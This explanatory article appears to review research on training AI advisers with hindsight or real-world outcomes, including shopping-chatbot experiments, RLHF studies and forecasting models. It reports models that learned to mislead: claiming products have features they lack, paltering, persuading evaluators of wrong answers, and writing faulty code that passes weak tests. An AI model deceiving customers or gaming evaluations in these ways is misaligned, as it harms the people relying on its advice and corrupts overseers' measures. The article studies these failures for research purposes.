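None of this feedback was a yes-or-no verdict, and factors such as the customer's mood affect comparisons less than thumbs ratings. The reason for waiting until the outcome is known applies equally to thumbs ratings, but these experiments don't show how much waiting would help with them.

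### People who found out what they had bought

Liang and colleagues then tested two of the trained shopping chatbots on 200 people, 100 per chatbot. The participants chose questions from a short menu, read replies the chatbot had generated in advance, and decided whether to buy. They rated the service, learned whether their purchase met the requirement, and rated the service again. Buyers could then keep the item or return it, and the researchers counted a return as regret.

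| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| First rating, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret | 64% | 23% |

The two advisers' ratings hardly differ at the end of the chat but differ clearly once the outcome is known. A company that asked customers only at the end of the chat would have had no reason to prefer the better adviser.

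The stakes were low, because the purchases were imaginary and the task took about five minutes. The participants also learned the outcome immediately and knew which advice had led to it. Someone who takes bad pension advice may find out 20 years later, and may attribute the loss to the stock market rather than the advice.

In a separate check, 30 people judged each of ten pairs of conversations, and the simulated customer agreed with the majority on all ten. This is encouraging, but a simulator that agreed with the majority only 74% of the time would still agree on all ten about one time in 20.

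The researchers also ran the shopping models, without further training, on general tests of truthfulness. HaluEval asks a model whether answers contain invented information. The original 8-billion-parameter model judged 57% of the question-answering cases correctly, compared with 50% after training on immediate feedback and 58% after hindsight training. On TrustLLM's tests for invented information, average accuracy was 44% for the original model, 43% with immediate feedback and 50% with hindsight. On TrustLLM's sycophancy measure, where lower is better, the scores were 0.685, 0.700 and 0.667 in the same order. The hindsight model did best and the immediate-feedback model worst on all three measures, but several of the differences are small, and 58% is still a poor score on yes-or-no questions.

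### Outcomes simulated by the adviser's own model

Liang and colleagues claim that hindsight works even when the AI's own world model supplies the outcomes. The world model may be wrong, but its mistakes don't depend on what the adviser tells the customer, so the adviser can't improve its score by misleading the simulator. To test this, they replaced the 70-billion-parameter simulator with the small model they were training as the adviser. With PPO, true utility was 0.12, compared with 0.18 with the large simulator and −0.71 with immediate feedback.

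This is good evidence for shopping, where a list of features is mostly enough to tell whether a purchase meets the requirement. Predicting whether a borrower can still afford a mortgage in ten years is much harder.

The claim also depends on the simulator not seeing the advice. If its prompt includes the adviser's statement that a television is 8K, it may simulate a delighted owner of an 8K television. The adviser could then influence the simulated outcome as well as the customer's expectation. Liang and colleagues suggest leaving the conversation out of the prompt. The simulator needs only the facts and what the customer did. Developers should also keep the simulator fixed during training. If it shared parameters with the adviser, training the adviser would change the simulator too.

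In these experiments the evaluator judged the outcome together with the conversation, so even when the outcome was known, a charming adviser might get a better rating for the same result.

A fully independent simulator can also reward bad advice if its errors favour the adviser. Suppose it puts the chance that the unlisted television is 8K at 80% instead of 30%. The false answer then has a simulated hindsight value of 0.8 − 0.2, or 0.6, which is higher than the honest answer's 0. In this example, the false answer scores higher whenever the simulator's estimate is above 50%.

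A simulator that is right on average can still teach the adviser to recommend bad investments. Suppose each of ten investments has a 30% chance of gaining 1 and a 70% chance of losing 1. The simulator gives five of them a 5% chance of a gain and the other five 55%, so its average is correct. But training favours whatever scores best, so the adviser will learn to recommend the second five. Each of these has an expected value of 0.1 in the simulator but −0.4 in reality. A company could look for such errors by comparing simulated and real outcomes for a random sample of customers.

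Another weakness is that an outcome shows only what happened after the choice the customer made. In one test, a customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks, and the shop had one for $950 and another for $770. The chatbot trained with hindsight mentioned only the $950 machine. The customer bought it and it met the requirement, so the outcome did not reveal that the customer had overpaid. Buying the cheaper machine was a counterfactual outcome, like the recovery a patient might have made if treatment had not stopped. When the researchers gave the evaluator full information, satisfaction aligned with true utility, but real customers rarely have that information.

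Evaluators must also look far enough ahead. Liang and colleagues prove that if they see the first N steps after a decision, the later steps can change the estimated difference between two policies by at most

γ^(N+1) × R / (1 − γ),

where R is the range of possible rewards at each step and γ is the weight of each step relative to the one before. With R = 1 and γ = 0.9, the limit is 3.1 after ten steps and 0.05 after 50. For someone who cares about the distant future, γ is close to 1 and the simulation has to run for much longer. This limit covers only the missing steps, and errors in the simulation come on top of it.

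### Training that raised approval of wrong answers

In an earlier study, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training a model for approval also makes people worse at judging its answers. They used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to score well on a reward learned from people's judgements. They trained one small model to answer questions about long texts, with two different reward models. They trained another to write programs and rewarded it for passing each program's two simplest tests, because their evaluators also relied on a few simple tests.

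People then judged answers from before and after training without knowing which was which. They had three minutes for a reading question and ten for a program, and could earn more by judging correctly. The researchers knew the right answers.

| | Reading, general reward model | Reading, task-specific reward model | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval, percentage points | +9.4 | +6.0 | +14.3 |
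| Wrong answers approved, before training | 46.7% | 41.0% | 29.6% |
| Wrong answers approved, after training | 70.2% | 65.1% | 47.9% |

The answers were barely more likely to be correct. The reading model had become better at selecting or inventing evidence for wrong answers, and the programming model wrote faulty programs that passed the evaluators' tests.

The noise rate ν is the share of wrong answers that people approve. If training can raise it, a correction based on the old rate will misestimate the model's accuracy. Suppose half of a model's answers are correct both before and after training, and evaluators always reject 20% of the correct ones. If ν rises from 0.47 to 0.70, approval rises from 63.5% to 75%. A developer who corrects the new figure with the old rates gets (0.75 − 0.47) / (0.80 − 0.47), or about 85%, and wrongly concludes that accuracy has risen from 50% to 85%. Developers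 would therefore have to measure the noise rates again after each round of training.

However, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reviewed the experiment's code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'* and concluded that major bugs may explain much of the result. In the reading task, the code cut the texts so short that the model usually couldn't find the answer, and the reward models judged its arguments without seeing the text. A model in that position can do little except guess and sound convincing. When Chandna and colleagues fixed these problems in one of the reading experiments, training made the model more accurate.

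They didn't repeat the tests with people or rerun the programming experiment. The evaluators in the study had the text, although one could argue that a reward model without it resembles an evaluator who has no time to read it. The pages missing from the model's own input are harder to justify. The experiment shows that badly designed training can produce persuasive wrong answers, but its figures are a poor guide to the effects of normal RLHF.

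Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) later examined the shopping experiments in more detail in *Machine Bullshit*. They varied what a chatbot knew about the feature the customer wanted and counted how often it claimed that the cheapest item had that feature.

| What the chatbot knew | Claimed the feature, before training | Claimed the feature, after training on immediate feedback |
|---|---|---|
| The item had the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
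| The listing didn't specify it | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The item lacked the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The researchers also used multiple-choice questions to measure the probability the model assigned to each claim. After training, the model's statements to customers followed these probabilities much less closely, but the probabilities themselves seemed no less accurate, so the problem was mainly in what the model told customers. This may help explain why a small model could supply useful simulated outcomes for its own training, since it still contained the information that the chatbot misreported.

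*Machine Bullshit* also tracked paltering, the use of true statements to mislead, such as praising a fund's past returns without mentioning its risks. Before training on immediate feedback, paltering was associated with a drop of 0.49 in the customer's utility. After training, the drop was 0.89, larger than the drop associated with unverified claims. A company that checked only whether each sentence was true would miss paltering. The measurements are rough, because another AI model labelled the statements and human raters often disagreed about which ones were misleading. The study also reused the trained models from the RLHS work, so it doesn't independently confirm that work.

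### Training on events that really happened

A simulator isn't necessary when the real outcome arrives soon enough. Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, trained a language model with 14 billion parameters on yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, a site where people bet on future events. The model read news headlines from before a chosen date and gave a probability, p. Its reward was

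R = −(p − y)²,

where y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. This is the Brier score with a minus sign. It rewards honest probabilities on average. If an event has a 70% chance, a forecast of 70% earns an average of −0.21, while a forecast of 100% earns −0.30 and a forecast of 50% earns −0.25.

GRPO, a standard training method, nevertheless pushed the model towards extreme forecasts. It compares several answers to the same question and divides the differences in reward by their spread. Suppose an event has a 90% chance, and the model gives two forecasts, 90% and 100%. The 100% forecast gets 0.01 more reward if the event happens and 0.19 less if it doesn't, so the 90% forecast is better on average. But dividing by the spread makes every gain and loss the same size, so training favours the 100% forecast because it gets the higher reward nine times out of ten.

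With this method, 39% of forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, and many were exactly 0% or 100%. Without the division, the share fell to 8%, but the model sometimes produced gibberish or switched languages, so Turtel and colleagues penalized both. They showed the model each question only once, in date order, because repeating questions taught it the answers.

The researchers trained the final model on 10,000 real questions and about 100,000 software-generated ones, then tested it on 1,265 questions, all with forecast dates after the last training question was resolved. The calibration error is the average gap between the forecast probabilities and how often the events happened. Lower is better for both measures.

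| Forecaster | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| The model before training | 0.215 | 0.089 |
| OpenAI's o1 | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| The trained model, seven forecasts combined | 0.190 | 0.062 |
| Polymarket prices | 0.151 | 0.043 |

Training on real outcomes clearly improved the model. It beat o1, a much larger model that was among the strongest of its time, but the prices set by people betting their own money were far more accurate than either model.

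Newer systems are designed to prevent the model from seeing the outcome before it makes a forecast. *FutureWorld* (2026) describes one that generates about 2,000 questions a day, stores the model's predictions, and computes the rewards once the outcomes are known. The model in *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) can search the web, so the researchers trained it on questions whose answers didn't exist yet. The questions they wrote themselves had to resolve within three to seven days of the forecast.

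Such short delays make training practical, but the consequences of a mortgage or an operation take much longer to appear. Forecasting is also easier to learn from than advising, because an election has a result whatever the model predicts. If an adviser persuades a patient to have surgery, nobody finds out how the patient would have done without it. The forecasting results show that models can learn from late and noisy outcomes, but they don't show that the same training would produce good advice.

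### Good decisions that turn out badly

Helzner (2026), in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, objects that the result of a choice usually depends on events the decision-maker couldn't control. A patient may die after a doctor rightly recommends an operation with a 95% success rate, and someone who spends their savings on lottery tickets may win. Helzner argues that outcomes measure the quality of decisions only under strong assumptions, for example that the decision-maker had the right incentives and enough information to learn the real probabilities.

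Averaging over many cases can answer much of this objection. Suppose one adviser's recommendations work out 70% of the time and another's 60%. With one client each, the worse adviser has the better result 18% of the time. With 100 clients each, the worse adviser has more successes about 6% of the time, and with 1,000 each, almost never. Good and bad luck also tend to cancel out when a model trains on many similar cases, as long as it doesn't memorise individual results.

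But this works only if each client's luck is independent of the others'. If an adviser told 1,000 people to buy houses just before a crash, their losses are closer to one piece of bad luck than to 1,000. Different advisers' clients must also be comparable, since a doctor who takes the sickest patients will have worse results than a colleague with the same skill. And the company must learn the outcomes of all the cases or a random sample of them, because people who were ruined may not answer a follow-up survey.

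Detecting rare disasters takes far more cases. Suppose some advice saves £100 in 999 cases out of 1,000 and costs £500,000 in the other. It loses about £400 per person on average, but a sample of 100 cases has a 90% chance of containing no disaster, in which case the advice would appear to save everyone £100.

In simulation, developers can run the same decision many times and average the results, whereas a real client gets only one result. Averaging removes the luck but leaves any bias in the simulator. Market prices can also reduce the effect of luck. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) uses them as the best available approximation of an event's true probability when it does not use the actual result. A price of 0.7 used as a label depends less on luck than a 1 or a 0, but it is the combined opinion of the people betting, so the model will also learn their mistakes.

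Helzner proposes checking whether a decision-maker's choices fit together, without using outcomes. His measure, α, is 0 for someone who chooses at random, and it rises as the person more reliably picks the option with the highest expected benefit according to their own beliefs and values. He tested it on choices by GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet about insurance claims and bets, varying the amount of randomness in the models' answers. He detected an effect of this variation on α in two of the four combinations of model and task. People could use the measure to identify an adviser that chooses erratically before outcomes are known. They can't use it to identify one whose choices consistently follow from a false belief, such as that a dangerous drug is safe. To catch that error, somebody still has to find out what happened to the patients.
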